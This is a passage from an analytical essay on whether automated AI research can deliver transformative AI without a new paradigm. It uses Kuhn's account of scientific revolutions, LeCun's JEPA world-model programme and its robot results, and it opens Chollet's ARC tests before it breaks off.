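# Whether transformative AI needs a new paradigm that automated research cannot supply

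## The argument that automated research cannot deliver transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society and the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasts of its arrival depend on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, from writing code to choosing and interpreting experiments. Such systems could bring transformative AI sooner than human researchers alone by speeding up the development of better AI. Some researchers doubt this because they think today's methods will stop producing progress too early, and that AI systems that do routine research will not supply the change in basic ideas the field needs. Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Ilya Sutskever, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning, each hold part of this view, for different reasons.

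### How current models are made

Most of the debate concerns the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units, and training adjusts them to reduce the network's mistakes. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each step.

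In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and adjust its weights until it predicts them well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but developers have not yet trained it to be useful.

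Reinforcement learning then shapes what the model does with that knowledge. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which of several answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code works. Developers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

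A model can also use computation to reason before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", and its training has rewarded steps that lead to good answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high before the grinding and sits dry before the drowning. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. This reasoning doesn't change the weights, so what the model works out in one session does not become a lasting skill.

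Scaling means improving a model by adding computation, data or parameters (mainly weights) to a known method. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 5 a year, and training data by a factor of about 2.5. If the growth in computation continued at that rate until 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much computation as they did when the estimate was published. According to one 2024 estimate, better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

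For about a decade, progress in AI came largely from bigger training runs. Since the start of 2025 it has come increasingly from reinforcement learning and from computation at the time of use, which makes reports of a stall hard to interpret. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave an example in her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*. The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's trouble with scaling up pretraining on the same day that the company unveiled o3, a reasoning model that Chollet, a noted sceptic, called a significant breakthrough on his own test. A claim that current methods have stalled therefore has to cover the combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning, not just pretraining.

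### Normal and revolutionary science

Debates like this one take the word "paradigm" from the physicist turned historian Thomas Kuhn, who used it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is the shared body of theories, methods and model solutions from which members of a field learn which problems to work on and what counts as solving them. Kuhn called research that solves problems within an accepted paradigm normal science. He described most of it as mopping up, such as measuring a constant more exactly or extending a law to new cases.

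Kuhn described normal science as solving puzzles, by which he meant problems that have a solution and rules limiting what counts as one. A jigsaw with pieces from two different boxes is not a puzzle in this sense, because it may have no solution and so cannot test anyone's skill. Kuhn thought many pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer, were not puzzles for the same reason. In normal research, scientists can often anticipate the result, sometimes in detail, and their ingenuity goes into reaching it. When a result falls outside the expected range, colleagues usually treat it as the scientist's failure rather than as a fact about nature.

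An anomaly is a finding that violates the expectations created by the paradigm. Further work resolves most anomalies. If an important one remains unresolved, researchers patch the theory in so many different ways that they no longer agree on what the theory is. Kuhn called this a crisis. It may end in a revolution, in which an incompatible paradigm replaces all or part of the old one.

Kuhn's example from chemistry is the eighteenth-century theory that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. This fitted wood, which loses weight in the fire, but metals gain weight when roasted. People had known about the gain for centuries without much concern, since few took weight as the measure of how much matter a thing contains. Newton's theory of gravitation and the wider use of the balance made the gain harder to ignore. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, others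 that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. By the early 1770s, he wrote, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists studying gases.

In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas released by heating red oxide of mercury. He took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine Lavoisier, who had suspected since 1772 that burning bodies absorb part of the air, studied the same gas. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct substance, now called oxygen, and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Priestley never accepted this conclusion. Both men had at first run the standard test for the "goodness" of air, which misled them because it was not designed to allow for a gas that behaves like oxygen.

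In the argument about AI, a conceptual shift is a change in the basic ideas of a field rather than an improvement within them.

### How AI could speed up AI research

The idea that machines might improve themselves is older than any of the methods above. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy specialists, quotes his prediction.

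Present-day versions start more modestly. Toner and colleagues divide the work of an AI company between research engineers, who write code, keep experiments running and fix bugs, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power. In these versions, AI systems first take over some of the engineering and make research perhaps 20% faster. Faster research produces better models, which can take over more of the work, including some of the scientists'. The speed-up grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, and the field quickly overcomes obstacles that would once have held it up for years. A forecast that relies on this loop to make transformative AI arrive sooner is an AI-accelerated timeline.

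By the July 2025 workshop, the leading companies were already using their best models to build the next ones. One employee described using them to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, far more than he could have made alone. It was less clear how much this would speed up progress. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups answered before the evidence from 2026 was available.

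### The four premises

People at the workshop who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau kept talking past each other, Toner and colleagues found, because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. A sceptic can grant that AI systems will write all the code and run all the experiments. The disagreement is about the work left over, and the sceptical argument comes apart into four premises:

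1. Current methods stall before they reach transformative AI.
2. What is missing is a conceptual shift and not many small improvements.
3. AI built by current methods cannot find that shift.
4. So automated research saves little time.

Stalling here means that no affordable amount of scaling produces transformative AI, even if systems keep improving in the near term. Bengio and colleagues include a scenario of this type, one of four that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, drew up for 2030. In that scenario, AI systems still cannot reliably learn new skills, form memories or stay coherent through long and complex tasks. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

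The claim that AI systems cannot find the missing idea draws on how they learn. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and within a paradigm researchers have one, such as lower prediction error or a better result on an agreed test, so normal science is well suited to automation. A conceptual shift changes what counts as a good result, and nobody can score attempts against a standard that does not exist yet. Toner and colleagues report a related suspicion among people who expect slow progress, that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to specify and assess. If so, rapid progress on such tasks would only bring the field to its next obstacle sooner.

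The argument reaches its conclusion through what Toner and colleagues call the Amdahl's law model, named after a rule in computer science that when engineers speed up some parts of a system, the unchanged parts limit the overall gain. Suppose human researchers would need twenty years to reach transformative AI, twelve to find the right idea and eight to develop it. AI systems that made development ten times faster but did not speed up the search would cut the total to 12.8 years. If the search needed only two of the twenty years, the same systems would cut the total to 3.8. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how long the search takes, which nobody knows in advance.

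Any one of the four premises can be false while the other three are true. For example, current methods might not stall, and could reach transformative AI through heavy spending, even if only a conceptual shift could produce a machine that learns as efficiently as a person. AI systems might never find that shift, but the economy would have changed without it. Automating research could still save little time if the supply of chips and electricity limited progress.

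Current methods might also stall without needing a new paradigm to fix them. Kuhn describes a similar case in astronomy. For decades, astronomers failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed altering the law of gravitation at small distances. In 1750 one of them found how to apply the existing laws correctly. In AI, this could mean a long series of repairs to memory, reliability and the ability to learn on the job, none of which needs a new basic idea. AI systems could then help even if they were as bad at conceptual shifts as the sceptics believe. But if each repair also required a slow and costly experiment, automating the rest of the work would not make transformative AI arrive much sooner.

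The claim about what AI cannot discover can also be false on its own, since a system that cannot transform the economy may still have a good idea. For example, a model that cannot learn a new job over several months might still propose a better theory of learning. The proposal might save little time, though, because human researchers might have been about to reach the same theory, or because testing it might take years.

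The argument's conclusion does not strictly follow from its premises. Even if current methods stall, the field needs a conceptual shift, and only humans can find it, automated normal science might still turn up the telling anomalies sooner and let people test their stranger guesses quickly. Once someone found the idea, AI systems could do the follow-up work in months. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie" in which human researchers have to keep making new kinds of contribution that AI cannot, but research may still move very fast. The sceptic must therefore also assume that the search for the idea takes up most of the time and that automation does little to shorten it.

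### Three strengths of "new paradigm"

How much has to change to count as a new paradigm depends on what the word means, and Kuhn did not use it consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Margaret Masterman criticised him for using the term in many ways, and he clarified it in a 1970 postscript. In the broad sense a paradigm is everything a scientific community is committed to, and in the narrow sense it is a model solution that others imitate. Kuhn also allowed for revolutions that only a few specialists notice. For example, X-rays upset the expectations of physicists who worked with cathode ray tubes, but astronomers could treat them as one more fact. Usage in AI is even looser. Toner and colleagues, for example, apply the word to having one language model grade another's outputs.

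In the weakest relevant sense, a new paradigm is a new kind of data or a new training objective. For example, developers might keep the transformer but train it to predict the consequences of actions instead of the next piece of text. By this standard, the field recently changed paradigms when developers began using verifiable rewards to train models to reason.

A new architecture is a larger change. Researchers would replace the transformer with a different kind of network, perhaps one with built-in lasting memory. They could keep much of the surrounding practice, including the datasets and judging models by their prediction error.

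The strongest sense of "new paradigm" is a new account of what learning is. At present, learning mostly means adjusting weights to reduce error or raise a score, and it mostly ends when training ends. A new account might make continual learning, which goes on during use and has lasting effects, part of the definition. It might also rank learners by sample efficiency (how little data or experience they need to reach a given level of skill) instead of final performance. Researchers who adopted it would disagree with their predecessors about which models were good, much as Lavoisier and Priestley disagreed about the nature of the gas now called oxygen.

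If a new objective is enough to count as a new paradigm (the weak sense), AI systems seem able to find one by trial and error, since they already generate training tasks by the thousand and developers can score the results. If a new paradigm requires a new account of learning (the strong sense), it is more believable that AI systems will miss it, but harder to show that transformative AI depends on it. A sceptic who uses the weak sense to argue that the field needs a new paradigm, and the strong sense to argue that AI cannot supply one, has not shown that the same missing idea satisfies both claims.

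## LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun thinks that language models are useful but that scaling them will never produce human-level intelligence. He won the 2018 Turing Award and developed the convolutional network, the design behind much of modern image recognition. In late 2025, he left Meta after about twelve years and co-founded AMI Labs to build an alternative. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in an April 2026 lecture that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and that this was "complete BS".

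LeCun set out the alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its abstract, reproduced in Benzon's *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, opens with three questions about how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, reason and plan, and represent the world at several levels of abstraction. The paper described a programme but no working system. In a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said that "we need to build rockets" and that he could offer the basic principles but not the details.

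LeCun's programme centres on a world model. At Brown, he defined this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. An agent with such a model can compare the predicted results of several actions before it acts. LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can do this, and that this makes them a bad and possibly dangerous way to produce actions.

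That goes too far if he means it literally. Current LLMs can describe what happens to a glass when somebody pushes it off a table, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote symbolic world models for itself on ARC-AGI, Chollet's family of tests. LeCun made a more defensible claim, about reliability, in Seoul in October 2026. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he said LLMs capture the knowledge in text, images and video but lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, made the same distinction in a talk covered in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026), saying that an LLM can explain gravity and mass but has trouble predicting exactly how an object will move.

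### What LeCun concedes and what he finds missing

LeCun acknowledges that current methods can do a lot. In his September 2026 keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision, he said that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins mathematics olympiads, according to the edited Chinese text in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. In Seoul he added that it proves theorems. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports his explanation that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, while most information in the real world is far less predictable. At the same event, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI replays knowledge that people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

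This is a very large exception for the argument about automated research, because AI researchers work mostly in mathematics and software. If LLMs can go beyond existing knowledge in those two fields, they might do the same in machine learning. LeCun would need a further reason to think that they cannot develop a new theory of learning.

His evidence that something is missing comes from tasks that people and animals find easy. A house cat can reach the top of a tall cupboard by bouncing off a wall and the furniture. Engineers can build a robot physically capable of this, he told the vision researchers, but cannot make it clever enough to do it by itself. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load a dishwasher almost without instruction. A seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, mostly without crashing, whereas car companies have billions of hours of recorded driving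 and still no "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere. Cars that come close to level 4, where no driver is needed within set limits, rely on extensive hand engineering, he said, including explicit world models. He links these examples to Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that computers can do integrals and play chess but fail at things any animal can do.

The driving example leaves out the teenager's first seventeen years. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours of looking, moving and watching other people, so the 20 hours of lessons are more like the last stage of training than all of it. LLMs also pick up many new tasks from a handful of examples after pretraining, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities. But 100,000 hours is still tiny compared with billions, so LeCun's point about sample efficiency still holds, at least against systems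 that learn to drive by copying recorded drivers.

These examples bear less clearly on transformative AI. LeCun is aiming for human-level intelligence, which he measures by how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. Software that did most scientific and office work might change the economy enormously before any robot could load a dishwasher. But without robots, its effects would be less likely to match those of the industrial revolution, because factories, farms and hospitals all depend on manual work.

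### Equal bytes of text and sight

LeCun's best-known argument about data is a short calculation, which he repeated in an interview reported in November 2026 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly all the text publicly available on the internet. Each token takes about 3 bytes to store. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. In the September keynote, he based that rate on two million fibres carrying one byte a second each.

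- Text: 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.6–0.9 × 10^14 bytes
- Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A person would need about 400,000 years to read the training text, while a child takes in as much data in four years. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The two totals match in raw bytes, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye receives at any moment is nearly the same as what it received a moment before. A child who stares at a wall for an hour still receives about 7 gigabytes. If, for illustration, the visual stream could be compressed a hundredfold without losing anything important, and text only fivefold, the text would contain more than ten times as much information as the child's four years of sight.

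However, a system that learns by predicting hidden parts of its input needs redundancy, because the visible parts must constrain the hidden ones. Video has plenty of it, since objects persist behind other objects and fall when unsupported. Text often leaves such facts out because every reader knows them. LeCun therefore has a reasonable case that sight contains information that text lacks. The byte count doesn't show how much that information matters, or whether a model could recover it from the very large number of sentences that mention it in passing.

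Children born blind are a problem for the calculation. They get no data through the optic nerve, and touch and hearing supply far less than sight would, yet they still learn to speak, reason and find their way around. Evidently a good enough learner can reach human-level intelligence without 10^14 bytes of visual data, which suggests that how people learn matters more than how much data they receive.

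Experiments with LeCun's own method support the same conclusion. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project LeCun co-authored, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. That is over sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, though at much lower resolution, and the model has nothing like a four-year-old's abilities.

The calculation also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now train their leading models on images and audio as well. LeCun doubts that this helps much. At a Paris conference in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. Yet Assran and colleagues connected their video model to a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained the pair to answer questions about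 video. It scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest and 76.9 on TempCompass, two tests of physical and temporal understanding, the best results for models of that size. On a third test, MVP, which scores answers in matched pairs, it reached only 44.5. Both sides can cite this work, because a language model can evidently make good use of video, but this one depended on a video network that had learned by LeCun's method without any text.

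### Compounding errors

Since 2023 LeCun's talks have often included a second calculation, about the way an LLM writes. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

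(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the probability of a correct answer is about 37%. At 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. Reducing the error rate to 0.001 only moves the problem to longer answers, since the probability at 1,000 tokens is then about 37%. If the assumptions held, long reasoning would be almost impossible for any system of this kind.

The assumptions do not hold. An answer can usually be phrased correctly in many ways, so an unexpected word isn't necessarily an error. Errors also cluster at a few hard steps, and a model that has set up a problem correctly is much less likely to go wrong in the routine parts. Most importantly, models can correct themselves, as the reasoning model that solved the coffee-bean riddle did. If a model repaired 95 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate would fall from 0.01 to 0.0005, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer would rise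 from 0.004% to about 61%.

LeCun's concession about theorems is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a proof can run to thousands of tokens and a single bad step can ruin it. At the September keynote, he said that chain of thought compensates for the network doing no reasoning while it produces any one token. He may be right, but if the compensation works, the success rate no longer has to fall exponentially with length.

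A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. A mistake can be corrected only if there is some sign of it. A faulty program fails its tests within seconds, while a faulty business plan may look fine for a year. For robots, the harm a mistake can do matters too. Garrido pointed out that a robot's error, unlike a chatbot's, can wreck equipment or injure someone.

World models also suffer from compounding error. Assran and colleagues report that their model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend, because each prediction becomes an input to the next. To limit this, they have the system plan again after every action, using a new camera image. A coding agent does something similar when it reads an error message and revises its program. Compounding error is therefore a problem for any system that acts for long without feedback, and not a special reason to prefer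 a world model to an LLM.

### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun proposes a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network converts its input into a set of numbers, called an embedding or representation, and a JEPA predicts these numbers instead of pixels or words.

LeCun avoids predicting pixels because most of them are impossible to predict. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frames depend on whether somebody walks in, and the current frame contains no information about that. Video generators invent plausible details instead. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where the path of a moving object is predictable but the exact position of each blade of grass is not. A representation can include the object's path and omit the positions of the blades.

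V-JEPA 2 learns from video clips in which the training program has hidden some patches. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into representations. Another, the predictor, takes these together with markers for the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts what the representations of the hidden patches should be. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct answers. If x is the clip with patches hidden, y the complete clip and m the position markers, training adjusts the encoder E and the predictor P to reduce

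‖P(m, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

Here E′ is the copy of the encoder, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences at the hidden positions only.

The system could succeed at this task without learning anything if the encoder gave every clip the same representation, because the predictor would then always be right. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper that applies the design to self-driving, calls this representation collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues set the weights of E′ to a moving average of the encoder's weights, rather than adjusting them directly to reduce the error. The correct answers therefore change slowly, and training can't simply move them towards the predictions. Other versions of JEPA add a term to the objective that favours more informative representations.

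At this point the model could fill in missing pieces of a video, but it did not take actions into account. The researchers next froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. It predicts the representation of the next camera image from the representation of the current one, the position of a robot's arm and gripper, and a movement. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

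The system plans from a picture of the goal. It generates hundreds of possible movements at random, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each predicted representation is from that of the goal picture. It then generates new candidates that resemble the best ones, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the system plans again. None of this requires a reward or any examples of the particular task.

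The main rivals among world models do generate video. Their developers are betting that a model will learn the laws of physics if it has to generate realistic enough frames. Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches by adapting Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia, to control the same robot arm. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose one action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials at picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else, and Cosmos succeeded in none. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a specialist might get better results from it. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites independent support, including a study which found that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct its input, makes its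 representations informative about actions.

### Results on robots

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, with no labels for the robot's task or whether it succeeded. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is a network that maps camera images and a goal directly to movements. Octo had learned by imitation from over a million recorded robot episodes. Both systems reached a given position in every trial. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, compared with 15% and 0% for Octo. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo. The samples were small, with ten trials per task in each laboratory, and the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand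 before they found one that worked well.

The pick-and-place scores also depended on human help. The researchers in effect planned the task for each system by giving it a picture of the object in the gripper, then one of the object near its destination, and then one of the final position.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta, New York University and other institutions, tested V-JEPA 2-AC with only the final picture as the goal, and its pick-and-place success fell to zero. The planner always chooses movements that make the scene more like the goal, but a robot that has to fetch a cup must first move its arm away from where the cup will end up. The researchers added a second world model that predicts over longer periods and plans in coarse steps, each of which becomes a goal for the original model. Success rose to 70% with a cup and 60% with a box. LeCun's 2022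 paper had proposed this kind of hierarchy, so the result counts as a successful prediction.

It also allows a comparison with π0.5, a stronger VLA model from Physical Intelligence, which succeeded with the cup in 68% of trials and with the box in 36%. The hierarchical planner roughly matched π0.5 on one object and did clearly better on the other, after training on about one seventy-seventh as much data. But π0.5 received its goals as written instructions and the planner received pictures, so their tasks were not quite the same.

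The largest test of a JEPA so far came from Meta in October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept a newer V-JEPA encoder fixed and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They then gave each model a single picture of the goal. These are the success rates on a real robot arm, with two VLA models for reference:

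| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

π0.5 placed objects in more than half of its trials and never once completed the lifting task, although placing an object normally involves lifting it. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. This fits LeCun's complaint that imitation produces skills only for the tasks in the data. The same table contains the best reply to him, though, because a model that takes its instructions in words was about twice as good as the largest RoboJEPA at the hardest task. The VLA models also only needed a sentence, whereas for RoboJEPA somebody had to place the object in the gripper by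 hand and photograph the desired result.

Zholus and colleagues also measured how RoboJEPA's prediction error falls as training computation grows. They fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where L is the error, C is the computation, E is the error that would remain however much computation they added, and the other letters are constants. The fit used only models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the two larger models to within about 0.001. In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a regular order. Models learned to move the arm to a chosen position at around 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, to get around an obstacle at around 10^21, and to push an object towards a target only at around 10^22. The fitted curve suggests that RoboJEPA is already close to its floor with the present data and training method. Training the models to predict further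 ahead lowered that floor.

Other groups have found large gains by changing the design. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around separate objects, reached its goals in 86.1% of 108 robot-arm planning cases, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. It had a goal image for each stage of a task, so its score isn't comparable with RoboJEPA's. *H-JEPA* (2026) gives each level of a planning hierarchy its own kind of representation and outperformed single-level planning with a fraction of the computation.

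These experiments show that a JEPA can plan simple manipulation in unfamiliar rooms after relatively little robot training. This is still far short of a ten-year-old's ability to load a dishwasher, and JEPAs and VLA models perform similarly enough that either approach could end up ahead.

### How much of a shift this would be

LeCun ended his September keynote by telling researchers to stop working on generative models and LLMs. His alternative shares more with those systems than this advice suggests. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are transformers that learn by adjusting weights to reduce a prediction error, and RoboJEPA improves with scale along a curve much like those fitted to language models. The differences are that the training objective has changed and the system chooses actions by searching through predicted outcomes. This is a new paradigm in the weak sense, a change of objective, with a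 new planning method added.

The JEPA work does not yet amount to a new account of learning. The robots in these tests ran on fixed weights, so they could not learn from failures such as dropping a cup. LeCun says that intelligence consists in learning new tasks quickly, but the published JEPA systems mostly handle new tasks by planning with what they learned beforehand.

His position also fits awkwardly with the claim that AI systems could not find the missing idea. If he is right, people had found it by 2022. Since then, researchers have worked on choosing encoders, lengthening the predictions used in training and adding levels of planning, all of which they can score. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error on recorded data tracks success at planning closely enough to stand in for many slow robot trials. AI systems seem best suited to speeding up this sort of research, so AI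 could still shorten timelines to transformative AI even if LLMs stall.

### AMI Labs

LeCun's company has enough money to test his ideas seriously. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the money as a seed round, the first stage of investment in a new company. The company is based in Paris and has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. French Tech Journal reports that about 40% of the investors are European, 33% American and 27% Asian.

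LeCun said in July that his world-model project had Mark Zuckerberg's support at Meta, but that in 2025 the company's AI organisation turned to catching up on LLMs. He also thought Meta was the wrong company for the project, because the uses he has in mind are industrial, such as controlling power plants and pharmaceutical production, and Meta does not mainly sell to other businesses. Factories may suit a world model better than homes do, because they produce a lot of sensor data and repeat the same processes.

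AMI Labs has shown less in public than its funding might suggest. French Tech Journal credits it with V-JEPA models that can flag physically impossible events in video, but Meta produced V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA, and led the work on hierarchical planning with several universities. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September, names AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy among world-model developers. Investors may know more, but for outsiders the case for AMI Labs rests largely on research that its staff did elsewhere or that former colleagues have continued.

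Garrido, who had worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta, described the company's thinking in Seoul on 14 October 2026. He presented the rise from 0% to 70% in pick-and-place as existing research, and he proposed combining world models with VLA models. The VLA model would quickly generate several possible actions, and the world model would predict the result of each so that the robot could choose the best. This plan is more conciliatory than LeCun's advice to abandon LLMs, because many VLA models are built on networks that learned from images and text. Garrido said that finding ways to use world models in real tasks now matters more than making the models slightly better. Long tasks remain difficult, he said, because prediction errors build up and planning takes a lot of computation. He hopes to deal with both problems by dividing tasks into stages and running more calculations in parallel.

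## Chollet's case from abstraction and the ARC-AGI tests

LeCun measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks. François Chollet turned the same idea into a formal definition and a set of tests in 2019, so his view can be tested more directly than LeCun's. Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and worked at Google until 2024. He now runs the research lab Ndea. He and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which develops the tests.

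### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Engineers can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing.

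Priors are what the system already knows when it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training examples. Chollet expressed all of these through the lengths of computer programs. Suppose that the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. If someone who already had the best program for the training examples needed only 100 more bits to write it, the difficulty would be 0.1. If they needed 800 more, it would be 0.8. Priors and experience are also measured against the 1,000 bits. For each task, the system's score is then roughly

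value of the skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the range. The full formula also averages over the different sequences of training data that the system might receive.

For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.8. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. The second starts with priors of 0.6 and needs experience of 1.0, so its score is 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

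Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. In practice the formula is a guide to designing tests. A good test should require little prior knowledge, give few examples and make every problem new. By this standard, an LLM earns little credit for passing the bar exam, because it has been trained on most of the internet.

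An obvious objection is that skill has economic value however a system acquired it. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* reports that Chollet contrasts two traditions in AI. Marvin Minsky thought of AI as automating tasks that people already do, while John McCarthy thought of it as solving problems that the system has not prepared for. Chollet sides with McCarthy, and compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. Minsky's kind of AI might be enough to transform the economy. But the claim that AI cannot find a conceptual shift is about McCarthy's kind, because no one can train a system on examples of an idea that nobody has had.

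### An ARC puzzle

Chollet published the first version of his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. This is one pair from a well-known puzzle, with dots for the black cells:

```
Input      Output

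# . #      # . # . . . # . #
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. # .      . # . . . . . # .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . # . # . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . # . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as high as the input. Wherever the input has a coloured cell, the matching block of the output contains a copy of the whole input, and the other blocks are black. Most people see the rule after two or three examples. They need only what small children know about objects, counting and simple geometry. Remembering the rule does not help with the next puzzle, which has a different one. A single cell of the wrong colour makes the answer wrong.

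### Two kinds of abstraction

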